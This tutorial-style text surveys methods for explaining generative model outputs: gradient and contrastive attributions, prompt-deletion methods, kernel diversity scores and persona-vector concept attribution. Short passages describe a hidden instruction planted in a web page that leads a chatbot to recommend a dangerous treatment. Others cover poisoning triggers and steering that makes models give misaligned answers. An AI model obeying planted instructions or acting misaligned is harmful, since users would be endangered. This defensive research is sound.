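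Checking this doesn't require the training data. A diffusion model's noise estimate is proportional to the slope of the log-probability, so shifting a noisy picture slightly and measuring how much the estimate changes reveals the curvature. The warning sign is high curvature in almost every direction. High curvature in only a few is weak evidence, because real images also vary very little in many directions. Even when curvature is high in almost every direction, the picture might show something that always looks the same, such as a company logo, which a model could learn from many separate sources.

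Finding the original still requires searching the training set. For a close copy, comparing images directly is simpler than any gradient method. Attribution can add an estimate of whether removing the original would stop the model from producing the copy. The choice of query matters again because a model that has memorised an image makes almost no error on it at low noise levels. A method based on the training loss could therefore give the image a low score, as happens with well-known facts in language models. D-TRAK and TID differentiate the output instead and should be less affected. If a private photograph appears in the training set 20 times, a useful test has to remove all 20 copies.

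Liu and colleagues warn that attribution scores alone don't establish copying or a right to payment. In their examples, every method, including plain visual similarity, returned skateboarding scenes as its top results for a generated skateboarder. For private images, preventing memorisation may be more practical than tracing it afterwards. The kernel theory suggests stopping training earlier, collecting more images or penalising the patterns that carry the memorised detail.

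## Explaining an output by its prompt and the model's internal parts

Suppose a chatbot summarises twelve web pages and its summary recommends a dangerous treatment. The person running the chatbot needs to know which page led to the recommendation, and the training data may not help with that. Many researchers therefore study the computation that produced the output, asking which words of the prompt or which parts of the network the output was sensitive to. These explanations are also much easier to check than claims about training data, because one can delete a page and run the model again, whereas testing the effect of a training example in the same way requires retraining the model.

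### Gradients with respect to the input

A language model converts each token $i$ of the prompt into an embedding $x_i$, which is a list of numbers. The input gradient is the list of rates at which an output $q$, such as the model's score for the next word, changes as those numbers change. The parameters stay fixed, whereas in training data attribution they are what varies. Adding up the absolute sizes of the entries shows how sensitive the output is to a token, but not in which direction. Gradient times input takes a dot product instead:

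$$\nabla_{x_i} q \cdot x_i.$$

For a linear model, this is exactly the input's share of the output. If $q = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ and the inputs are 2 and 1, the shares are 6 and $-2$, which add up to the output of 4.

Neural networks often level off, and the gradient can then miss an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x),$$

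which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives $x$ a score of zero, although the output would fall to 0 if $x$ did. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline $x'$ and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the input:

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

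With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.5. The score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the full change in the output.

The scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. The exact path kernel of Bell and colleagues adds up for the same reason, but its path follows the parameters during training. In practice, the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. The result depends on the baseline, which is commonly a black image for pictures and an embedding of zeros for text. The zero embedding doesn't correspond to any word, so the model may behave differently along much of the line than it does on real text.

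### Why this word and not that one

A language model makes a separate prediction for every token it generates, and each prediction can have its own explanation. Each prediction also combines several choices. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Methods such as gradient times input usually give the highest score to the last word before the prediction. In this example that word is "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking".

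Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, ask instead why the model predicted one word rather than another. They take the gradient of the difference between the two words' scores:

$$\nabla_{x_i}\left(q_{\text{barking}} - q_{\text{crying}}\right) \cdot x_i.$$

This is the same as subtracting one word's explanation from the other's, as in this example with invented numbers:

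| | stop | dog | from |
|---|---|---|---|
| barking | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| crying | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| walking | $-0.2$ | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| **barking, not crying** | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **barking, not walking** | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |

The word "from" supports all three verbs equally, so it does not help explain the choice among them. In GPT-2 also, "dog" favoured "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favoured "barking" over "walking".

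Yin and Neubig tested contrastive explanations on sentences in which a known word determines which later word is grammatical, as "teenagers" requires "themselves". Ordinary explanations sometimes found the known word no better than random scores did. Contrastive explanations mostly beat random scores, and they tended to help most when the known word was far from the word being predicted.

They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. When GPT-2's own prediction was wrong, the contrastive version raised their accuracy only from 48% to 52%, which is about chance. People usually want an explanation because the model has made a mistake, so this result is discouraging.

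### Whole answers and local models

Explaining a whole answer requires turning it into a single number. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to do this. If the model's probabilities are available, one can average the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Many commercial models return only text, so for those one can run the model on an altered prompt and measure how similar the new answer is to the original.

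A model that returns only text gives no gradients either. LIME, a widely used method for such cases, alters the input many times and fits a simple linear model to the results. For altered prompt $k$, let $z^{(k)}_j$ be 1 if part $j$ is still there and 0 if not, and let $S^{(k)}$ be the number for the answer. The method chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_k \pi_k \left(w_0 + w^\top z^{(k)} - S^{(k)}\right)^2,$$

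and $w_j$ becomes the score of part $j$. The factor $\pi_k$ is a proximity kernel, which gives more weight to prompts close to the original. In gSMILE, an extension of LIME to generative models, Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, use

$$\pi_k = e^{-(\delta_k/\sigma)^2},$$

where $\delta_k$ is the distance in meaning between the two prompts' words. With a width $\sigma$ of 0.5, a prompt at a distance of 0.2 has a weight of 0.85, and one at a distance of 1 has a weight of 0.02.

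The user chooses the proximity kernel, which only determines how much each trial counts in the fit. It has little in common with a tangent kernel, which comes from the model's gradients.

The kernel width can change the explanation. Suppose passage A of a prompt states a fact plainly and passage B only hints at it. Removing A lowers the log-probability of the answer by 2, removing B changes nothing, and removing both lowers it by 6. If the prompt without either passage has almost no weight, the scores reflect single deletions, so A scores 2 and B scores 0. If all four versions of the prompt count equally, each score averages a passage's effect with and without the other passage present, so A scores 4 and B scores 2.

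MExGen, the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, removes only a few parts of the prompt at a time, so each altered prompt stays close to the original. It scores sentences first and then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words, which limits the number of runs a long prompt needs. To test it, they gradually removed the highest-scoring text, up to a fifth of the tokens, and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. For a small model summarising news articles, MExGen's LIME-like version scored 14.7, compared with 10.7 for PartitionSHAP, an existing method that averages each part's effect over combinations of other parts. Removing one part at a time scored 14.1, so the fitting in the LIME-like version added little.

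The evidence for gSMILE is weaker. For one prompt, its linear fit explained about 70% of the weighted variation in the outputs of three older chatbots. The explanations were also unstable. Adding an irrelevant token to the end of a prompt changed which words counted as important, with an overlap of 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.45 for the other two models (1 would mean no change). Dehghani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 as evidence of faithfulness, but it is between three models' benchmark accuracy and how well gSMILE found keywords chosen in advance, so it doesn't test whether those words affected the output.

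The same procedure works for image editors that follow written instructions. In *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, Dehghani (2025) altered the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing" and found that the edited pictures showed snow only when the word "snowing" remained.

### Attention heads and other internal parts

Researchers can score attention heads, layers or the connections between them in much the same way. The most direct test runs the model on two prompts that call for different answers. It then copies one component's activation from the second run into the first and measures how far the preference for the first answer falls. This takes one run per component. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the component's activations in the two runs, gradient times input estimates the effect for all components at once as

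$$(h_1 - h_2)\,\frac{\partial q}{\partial h},$$

and integrated gradients averages the slope over the line between the two runs.

Components interact, however, so the ten with the largest separate effects may not be the ten that best reproduce the answer together. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn the ranking by gradient descent instead. Each component has a score $s_i$, and each training step draws a random number $k$ of components to keep. The fraction of component $i$ that the model keeps is

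$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i + c_k)}},$$

where the constant $c_k$ makes the fractions add up to $k$. The rest of the activation comes from the other prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. With three components scored 2, 0 and $-2$, the model keeps 71%, 25% and 4% of them when $k$ is 1, and 96%, 75% and 29% when $k$ is 2. Because every fraction rises with $k$, a single ranking serves for sets of every size.

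The method scored 5.6 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 pairs of models and tasks, and the runner-up scored 1.95. That gap probably overstates the improvement, because large sets of components dominate the score and the method trains on the same quantity the benchmark measures, which is how far the original answer stays ahead of the alternative. Arora and colleagues also measured how often a set preserves the right preference, with more emphasis on small sets. On this measure, integrated gradients came close to the method and did slightly better for some kinds of component.

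The method can also score the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights. In one experiment, it traced a chatbot's refusals to a small fraction of those changes.

### Estimating every deletion at once

Measuring each token's effect by deleting it from the prompt takes one run per token, which is impractical for long documents. A single gradient computation estimates the effects of all the tokens, but only as a linear approximation. Suppose the log-probability of an answer falls by $0.5w + 2w^2$ as we fade out a passage by increasing $w$ from 0 to 1. The gradient at $w = 0$ predicts a total fall of 0.5, but the true fall is 2.5.

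Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the missing terms. They compute the gradient and its higher derivatives along random directions, each of which changes the weights of all the tokens together, and combine the results into an estimate for each token. For an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, the number of model calls grows as

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon},$$

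whatever the length of the prompt. They also prove that no method using the same kind of calls can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Leaving out the constants, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 requires about 215 calls for a prompt of a thousand tokens or a million. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary run, and the guarantee requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly.

Their experiment is a proof of concept. Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, answered a question using 12 short passages, one of which contained the answer. That passage had the largest gradient, so the researchers measured its effect exactly and estimated the effects of the other 11 with the new method. The estimates varied less than those of an earlier sketching method with the same number of random directions. But the researchers acknowledge that with only 12 passages, deleting each one in turn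 may be faster.

### Sanity checks and impossibility results

An explanation of what a model has learned should change if the model loses what it learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and compared the heat maps before and after. Plain gradients changed, but guided backpropagation, a popular variant, produced nearly the same maps, which suggests that it was mostly tracing edges in the picture. Multiplying the gradient by the input can also mislead, because the picture's outline can show through even when the gradient is noise. A method should pass this test at a minimum, but it can respond to the weights and still rank the wrong inputs highest.

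Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete, and both score an input on its own when it doesn't interact with the others. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in the worst case, any method with these two properties does no better than random guessing at determining how a model responds to changes near a given input.

The problem arises even with a single input. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. One model is $f(x) = x/2$. Another starts at 0, rises to 3 at $x = 1$, and then falls to 1 at $x = 2$. Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. Yet as $x$ approaches 2 from below, the first output rises and the second falls. For models as flexible as neural networks, a pair with equal scores exists for any two local behaviours someone might want to tell apart.

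The plain gradient distinguishes these two models. It also correctly shows that small changes make no difference at $x = 2$ in the saturation example. Integrated gradients instead measures each input's share of the difference in output from the baseline. This share can also differ from the effect of deleting the input. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, although setting $x_2$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

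Trained networks might not behave like the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing. Simpler local methods such as the gradient could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to random. The researchers advise stating the question precisely and answering it by running the model on altered inputs, as the deletion methods do. Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply to their method, because the method learns only a ranking, whose scores need not add up to any particular total, and trains directly on the task of interest.

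*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. If two features carry nearly the same information, two equally good models can rely on different ones, so a ranking that is faithful to one model will be wrong for the other. This is a serious problem for claims about which features matter in general, but it matters less to someone explaining a single chatbot, who only needs a ranking that is faithful to that model.

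### Finding a trigger in the prompt

If one of the twelve web pages contains a hidden instruction, deleting that page should make the dangerous recommendation much less likely. Liaw and colleagues mention detecting certain poisoning attacks as one use of such methods. Once the page is identified, the person running the chatbot can block it without retraining the model. A contrastive query, which asks why the model recommended this treatment rather than a safe one, would help exclude words that only set the topic. However, deleting one page at a time can miss a trigger that appears on two pages, because either copy may be enough to produce the recommendation.

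These methods don't identify the training data responsible for an output. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions, and both plain and integrated gradients satisfy this. But different training sets can produce the same function. In the earlier straight-line example, duplicating a training point halved each copy's contribution but didn't change the line, so its input attributions didn't change either. Similarly, a phrase that triggers a harmful answer might have this effect because of one poisoned document or thousands of ordinary ones. Scores for attention heads can differ between networks that compute the same function, but they are also computed from the finished weights and don't show which examples shaped those weights.

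Knowing which phrase triggered the harmful answer can still help with the search for training data, because it suggests a more precise query, such as how much more likely the phrase makes that answer than a safe one. Deleting the phrase without doing that search leaves the model unchanged, so a differently worded prompt may produce the same answer.

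## Explaining a generator by comparing its outputs

If a chatbot recommends a dangerous treatment, that one answer can't show whether it does so every time someone asks or once in a thousand times. Likewise, one picture of a male doctor is unremarkable, but a generator that draws a man in 99 of 100 pictures of doctors has learned an imbalance. On this view, the distribution of a generator's outputs shows what it has learned, so explaining the generator means saying what kinds of output it produces, how often, and how this differs from some reference.

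A kernel can describe the distribution of a generator's outputs from samples alone. Unlike the tangent kernel, it needs no gradients, so it also works for commercial models whose weights are secret. In *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, Gruber and Buettner (2024) used a kernel to measure how similar a language model's repeated answers to a question were. On two question-answering tests, this similarity predicted the model's performance better than existing measures of uncertainty did.

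### Groups of outputs and their shares

The first step is to turn each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate network computes from the image or text. A common choice of kernel is then the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x, x') = e^{-\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2},$$

which gives 1 for identical outputs and nearly 0 for outputs much farther apart than the bandwidth $\sigma$. Dividing the table of similarities $K$ by the number of outputs $n$ gives the normalised kernel matrix, $K/n$. Its eigenvalues are never negative, and they add up to 1 because every output has a similarity of 1 with itself. If the outputs fall into well-separated groups, each large eigenvalue is roughly one group's share of the outputs, and its eigenvector has its largest entries at the members of that group.

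Take four images that form two pairs, with identical images within each pair and no similarity between the pairs. The normalised matrix is

$$\frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and its nonzero eigenvalues are $1/2$ and $1/2$. If three images are alike and one is different, they are $3/4$ and $1/4$.

*The Vendi Score* (2022) turns the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ into an effective number of distinct outputs, which is the exponential of their entropy:

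$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(\sum_i \lambda_i \log \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\right).$$

The two pairs score exactly 2. The uneven set scores about 1.75, because the fourth image adds less variety than a second pair would. The Rényi kernel entropy score, or RKE, uses squares instead:

$$\text{RKE} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \left(\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j)^2\right)^{-1}.$$

For the uneven set this is $1/(9/16 + 1/16) = 1.6$. (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) uses the same name for the logarithm of this number.)

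Both scores belong to a family with an adjustable order $\alpha$,

$$\left(\sum_i \lambda_i^\alpha\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

where the Vendi score is the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and RKE is the case $\alpha = 2$. The order determines how much rare groups count:

| Order | Two and two | Three and one | 99 and one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.97 | 1.72 |
| 1 (Vendi) | 2 | 1.75 | 1.06 |
| 2 (RKE) | 2 | 1.60 | 1.02 |
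| Infinite | 2 | 1.33 | 1.01 |

A low order is better for detecting rare groups. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity. It recommends the infinite order, where the score depends only on the largest eigenvalue, for detecting duplicates and memorised images.

The eigenvalues do not always equal the fraction of images in each group. Two images with a similarity of 0.5 also give eigenvalues of $3/4$ and $1/4$, and so the same scores as the uneven set of four, but the second eigenvector contrasts the two images rather than picking out a group. It is therefore worth looking at the images behind an eigenvector before naming it.

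### What one generator produces more often than another

Two generators can have the same diversity score and produce entirely different things. Zhang, Li and Farnia (2024), in *An Interpretable Evaluation of Entropy-based Novelty of Generative Models*, look for the groups that one of them produces more often. Write $\phi(x)$ for the list of numbers whose dot products give the kernel, and $C_X$ for the average of $\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$ over a generator's outputs. This matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $K/n$. Their method, Kernel-based Entropic Novelty or KEN, subtracts the matrix for a reference set $Y$:

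$$C_X - \eta\, C_Y.$$

If a well-separated group makes up a share $p$ of the generator's outputs and $q$ of the reference, it contributes an eigenvalue of about $p - \eta q$. A positive eigenvalue therefore indicates a group that is more than $\eta$ times as common in the generator's outputs as in the reference, and the corresponding eigenvector shows which images belong to that group.

Suppose a generator's pictures of people at work are 60% office workers, 30% builders and 10% nurses, and the reference has 40%, 30% and 30%. With $\eta = 1$, the only positive eigenvalue is 0.2, for office workers. Swapping the two sets shows which group the generator underrepresents, and the only positive eigenvalue is then 0.2, for nurses. With $\eta = 2$, office workers no longer have a positive eigenvalue in the original comparison, because they are only one and a half times as common as in the reference.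 Nurses still have one in the swapped comparison, $0.3 - 2 \times 0.1 = 0.1$.

The KEN score summarizes the positive eigenvalues as $\sum_i \lambda_i \log(S/\lambda_i)$, where $S$ is their total. If the generator overproduces only one group, $S = \lambda_1$ and the score is zero, no matter how large the excess is. The eigenvalues and the images are therefore more useful than the score for finding skew.

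Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Differences in Generative Models*, made the comparison practical for large sets of samples. Their method, FINC, approximates the kernel with $r$ random waves:

$$k(x,x') \approx \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} \cos\left(\omega_j \cdot (x - x')\right).$$

Each output becomes a list of $2r$ numbers, a sine and a cosine for each of the $r$ waves. With 1,000 waves, the matrix to analyse has 2,000 rows, however many images there are.

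All such comparisons depend on the reference. *Towards a Scalable Reference-Free Evaluation of Generative Models* (Ospanov, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared images of ordinary elephants with images of brightly coloured ones, both generated with Stable Diffusion XL. The coloured set looked more varied, and its Vendi and RKE scores were higher. Standard measures that used photographs of Indian elephants as the reference didn't register the added variety.

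### Variety from the prompt and variety from the model

A generator that draws one dog for every prompt about dogs and one cat for every prompt about cats will look diverse if people ask for both. Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, separate this variety from the model's own. They build one kernel matrix for the outputs, $K_X$, and another for the prompts, $K_T$, and multiply them entry by entry. Two outputs then count as alike only if their prompts are also alike. With $H$ for the entropy of a matrix's eigenvalues, the conditional score is

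$$\exp\left(H\left(\tfrac{1}{n} K_X \odot K_T\right) - H\left(\tfrac{1}{n} K_T\right)\right).$$

Suppose the two pairs of identical images are two dogs and two cats. If two prompts were for a dog and two were for a cat, the prompt matrix equals the image matrix, both entropies are $\log 2$, and the conditional score is 1 because all the variety came from the prompts. If all four prompts were "an animal", the prompts have zero entropy and the conditional score is 2. The ordinary Vendi score is 2 in both cases.

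Jalali and colleagues ran a larger version of this test with up to ten kinds of animal. The Vendi score rose with the number of kinds whether or not the prompts named them. The conditional score rose clearly only when the prompts didn't name the animal. It also rose from 45.4 to 49.6 when the researchers raised the temperature of Llama 2, a language model, from 0.4 to 1.3, which made its word choices more random. They used 20,000 short stories at each temperature.

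In another experiment, the image generator PixArt-α scored 82.8 for prompts about dogs and 21.3 for prompts about airplanes. Jalali and colleagues take this as a sign that such models treat different kinds of prompt unequally. But real dogs may vary more than real airplanes, at least in the embedding, and only a comparison with photographs could rule that out. *PromptSplit* does compare the outputs of two models, and finds the categories of prompt on which they differ most.

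### Diversity lost in training

*Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) tests whether image generators produce outputs as diverse as the data they imitate. It compares outputs from existing generators, none newer than 2023, with real images, using the same embedding, kernel and sample size (up to 20,000) for both. The generated images had lower Vendi and RKE scores than the real images in all 21 combinations of model and dataset for which the paper lists both scores.

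| Dataset | Vendi score of real images | Most diverse generator | Least diverse generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 2,534 | 2,280 (ADM, a diffusion model) | 1,655 (BigGAN) |
| FFHQ (faces) | 513 | 344 (StyleGAN-XL) | 153 (Efficient VDVAE, an autoencoder) |
| LSUN (bedrooms) | 275 | 239 (the diffusion model of Ho and colleagues) | 197 (StyleGAN) |

The loss was greatest for faces, where even the best generator had only two thirds of the diversity of the photographs.

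They suggest that the limited size of training sets is part of the cause, because a small sample is on average less diverse than its source. For example, two flips of a fair coin match half the time, giving a Vendi score of 1, and differ half the time, giving a score of 2. Averaging the logarithms of these scores corresponds to a score of 1.41, which is lower than the coin's own score of 2. Farnia and colleagues prove that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score never falls as the sample grows.

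In a test of the idea, StyleGAN-XL had a Vendi score of 2,203 when trained on about a million ImageNet images, 1,432 when trained on 500,000, and 255 when trained on 100,000. A diffusion model scored 295 when trained on 70,000 faces, 261 when trained on 35,000, and 170 when trained on 17,500.

Less training data leads to less diverse output, but the coin-flip effect can't account for most of the loss. A model that picked at random from 100,000 varied training images would repeat itself in only about 9% of 20,000 outputs, and its score would be close to that of real images. StyleGAN-XL scored a tenth of that. Farnia and colleagues also note that the models trained on less data didn't reproduce their training images well enough to recover the diversity. Apparently, most of the variety was in the training set, and the model failed to learn it.

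Gradients can restore some of the missing diversity without retraining. As a diffusion model generates a picture, guidance repeatedly shifts it in the direction that most reduces its squared similarity to earlier pictures. For DiT-XL-2, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, this raised the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, from 604 to 751 and also brought the pictures closer to real ones on standard measures. Real images scored 1,748, so guidance closed about an eighth of the gap. *SPARKE* (2025) takes the prompts into account, so that guidance mainly separates pictures with similar prompts and doesn't push a picture of a dog away from one of an airplane.

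### Choosing the embedding and the sample size

The numbers in these comparisons mean little by themselves. Two images at a distance of 1 have a Vendi score of almost exactly 2 with a bandwidth of 0.2, and 1.06 with a bandwidth of 5. ImageNet's real images had a Vendi score of 2,534 but an RKE of only 37, and neither is close to 1,000, the number of categories in the dataset.

Sample size also affects the scores, especially the Vendi score, which was still rising at 20,000 real images. In the guidance test, ImageNet's Vendi score was about 30% lower than in the main comparison, while its RKE was nearly the same (36.4 against 36.8). A smaller sample would explain this. Exact Vendi scores become impractical beyond about 20,000 outputs, because computing the eigenvalues for $n$ outputs takes on the order of $n^3$ operations. RKE needs only the squared similarities, which take about $n^2$ operations.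 Ospanov and colleagues approximate both scores using random waves, so the work grows only in proportion to $n$. The conditional Vendi score needs even more samples and hadn't settled at 25,000, so Jalali and colleagues recommend either conditional RKE or a version of the conditional Vendi score that keeps only the 10,000 largest eigenvalues, both of which settled before 15,000.

However, larger samples can't correct a poor embedding. If the embedding gives almost the same numbers to a face with darker skin and one with lighter skin, a generator could stop producing one of them without any change in its score. Farnia and colleagues repeated their comparison with four embeddings, and in each of them the real images were at least as diverse as the generated ones. The overall result is therefore unlikely to be due to one embedding, but all four could still miss the same feature. Someone concerned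 about a particular group should first check that the embedding separates known examples of that group from other examples.

### From a gap to its cause

When a generator's output is skewed, the most useful result is usually a list of overproduced and neglected groups, with examples. A total diversity score can hide the skew, because a generator that draws every doctor as a man might still score well by varying the rooms and the lighting. Gruber and Buettner split a generator's error into noise in the data, variance between separately trained models, and bias, the error that remains after averaging those models. They found the loss of minority groups entirely in the bias, which suggests that pooling the outputs of several models trained in the same way would not bring a lost group back.

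Comparing outputs can show that a group is missing, but not why. The training set may have contained few examples, a filter may have removed them, or the model may have failed to learn them. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text to Image Models* (2025), which searches for differences without a kernel, found that PixArt illustrates prompts about loneliness with wet streets and that Stable Diffusion 3.5 tends to show African American people in media professions. The supplement, *Discovering Divergent Representations* (2025), reports that PixArt and another generator, Playground, often differ from other models in similar ways, although they have different base models. The researchers suspect the training data is the reason, since the developers of both selected highly aesthetic images, but the outputs alone can't confirm this. Farnia and colleagues could draw conclusions about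 causes only because they changed the training set and retrained the model.

Training data attribution could trace an overproduced group by using its most typical generated images as the query. A neglected group is harder to trace because the generator produces few images of it. If the training set never contained the group, there are no examples to find or filter out, and the developer has to collect some.

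## Explaining a behaviour by concepts instead of examples

No single reply captures a behaviour such as sycophancy, although one typical picture can represent a group of overproduced images. On the concept view, such a behaviour corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activations, and attribution should start from that direction.

Kowal and colleagues show what can go wrong when a behaviour is explained from a single reply. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, on a mixture of neutral and extreme opinions, then asked it how to get revenge. It recommended a weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. When they grouped the training data by topic, influence functions gave the highest scores to topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food. Using a direction for "evil" instead of the reply surfaced historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

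### Finding a direction for a concept

The simplest way to find a direction is to compare answers that show a trait with answers that don't. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced directions of this kind in 2025 as persona vectors. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure. The model answers the same questions under two instructions, one asking for the trait and one for its opposite. An LLM judge discards answers that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction. For each remaining answer, the researchers average the activations at one layer over all the answer's tokens, and the persona vector is the difference between the two groups' means:

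$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}.$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations. If they average $(4, 1)$ for flattering answers and $(1, 2)$ for candid ones, the difference is $v = (3, -1)$. The dot product of $v$ with a new answer's activations measures how flattering the answer is.

The direction can instead come from a classifier, and either kind of direction is a probe. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee had a larger model write answers at both extremes of a behaviour, then trained a logistic regression to separate the activations for the two sets of answers.

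A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled answers. It approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

$$a(x) \approx b + \sum_i s_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Most of the strengths $s_i$ are zero for any given token. Each feature's direction $d_i$ is a candidate concept, but someone still has to work out which features matter. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared models fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice with models fine-tuned on good advice in the same field. They read descriptions of the features that had become more active and picked about 30 per model.

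The usual test of a direction is steering, which means adding it to the activations while the model generates text. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, steering with about a fifth of the chosen features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers. The strongest feature produced them 62% of the time, whereas fine-tuning on harmful advice had reached at most 35%. Random features from the same pool almost never had this effect. The rise in a feature's activity during fine-tuning did not predict how well it steered, so much of the success in choosing features came from their descriptions.

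A model can learn these directions long before it learns the behaviour being explained. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from the language model OLMo-3-7B after 0.22% of pretraining, and these early vectors still steered the finished chatbot. Fine-tuning data may therefore strengthen a concept the model already had, in which case tracing the behaviour to that data won't explain where the concept came from. Some researchers trace the concept itself to training data. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) does this for a model that recognises individual gorillas, and cites earlier work that found the training images behind a probe for "snakes".

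Comparing answers fails if the model refuses to show the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b because the model did not write the evil answers. A vector extracted from a fine-tuned variant worked on the original model, but this requires such a variant.

### From Concept Influence to a dot product

Let $a(x)$ be the activations at the chosen layer for a text $x$. The concept's activation is

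$$f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x).$$

Concept Influence, the method of Kowal and colleagues, is an influence function with $f_v$ as the query in place of the loss on a reply. The effect of giving training example $z$ more weight is proportional to

$$-\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

A positive score means that training more on $z$ would make the concept more active on $x$, so the method still needs a test text. Kowal and colleagues used up to five of the fine-tuned model's replies, those an LLM judge had rated as showing the trait most strongly, and averaged their gradients. The exact wording matters less than before because the gradient is taken of the concept's activation rather than the likelihood of those particular words.

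For Qwen, the method uses the activations at layer 20, which don't depend on the layers above it. If a training example changes only what those upper layers do with the concept, the method gives it no credit for that change.

The first shortcut drops the Hessian. Write $J(x)$ for the matrix of rates at which the layer's activations on $x$ change with each parameter, and $g(z)$ for the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta f_v(x) = J(x)^\top v$. The training gradient is $J(z)^\top g(z)$ for all the parameters that can affect $a$. The score becomes

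$$-v^\top J(x)\, J(z)^\top g(z) = -v^\top M\, g(z).$$

The cross-input kernel matrix $M = J(x)J(z)^\top$ is a tangent kernel that gives a table of values for each pair of texts. It describes how pushing each activation on the training text would move each activation on the test text. This step drops the correction for curvature. That correction can change the sign of a score, as it did for the two conflicting gradients in the earlier example.

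The next shortcut sets $M$ to the identity matrix, leaving

$$-v \cdot g(z).$$

The formula no longer includes the test text, so it assumes that any push on the activations during training carries over unchanged to every other text. Take $v = (3, -1)$ and a training example about code that pushes the activations by $-g = (-1, -5)$. The shortcut gives a score of $-3 + 5 = 2$, so the example seems to encourage flattery. But suppose that training on code can move only the first activation on the test question. Then the true effect is $-3$, and the example discourages flattery. This is probably why the shortcuts are less reliable when the training data and the behaviour come from very different domains, as Kowal and colleagues found with mistakes in mathematics and the "evil" trait.

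Computing $g(z)$ still takes a backward pass through part of the network. The projection difference, which comes from the work on persona vectors, replaces it with a comparison of two answers to the training prompt:

$$v \cdot \left[a(\text{training answer}) - a(\text{model's own answer})\right].$$

Substituting the difference in activations for $-g$ is plausible because training pulls the model from its own answer towards the one in the data. The substitution would be exact if the loss were half the squared distance between the two sets of activations. The next-token loss has a different form, so there is no bound on the error.

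Generating the model's own answers takes most of the remaining time. Leaving them out gives the vector filter, $v \cdot a(\text{training answer})$, which ignores what the model already does:

| | Activations of training answer | Activations of model's own answer | Vector filter | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | $(4, 2)$ | $(4, 3)$ | 10 | 1 |
| Example B | $(2, 0)$ | $(1, 2)$ | 6 | 5 |

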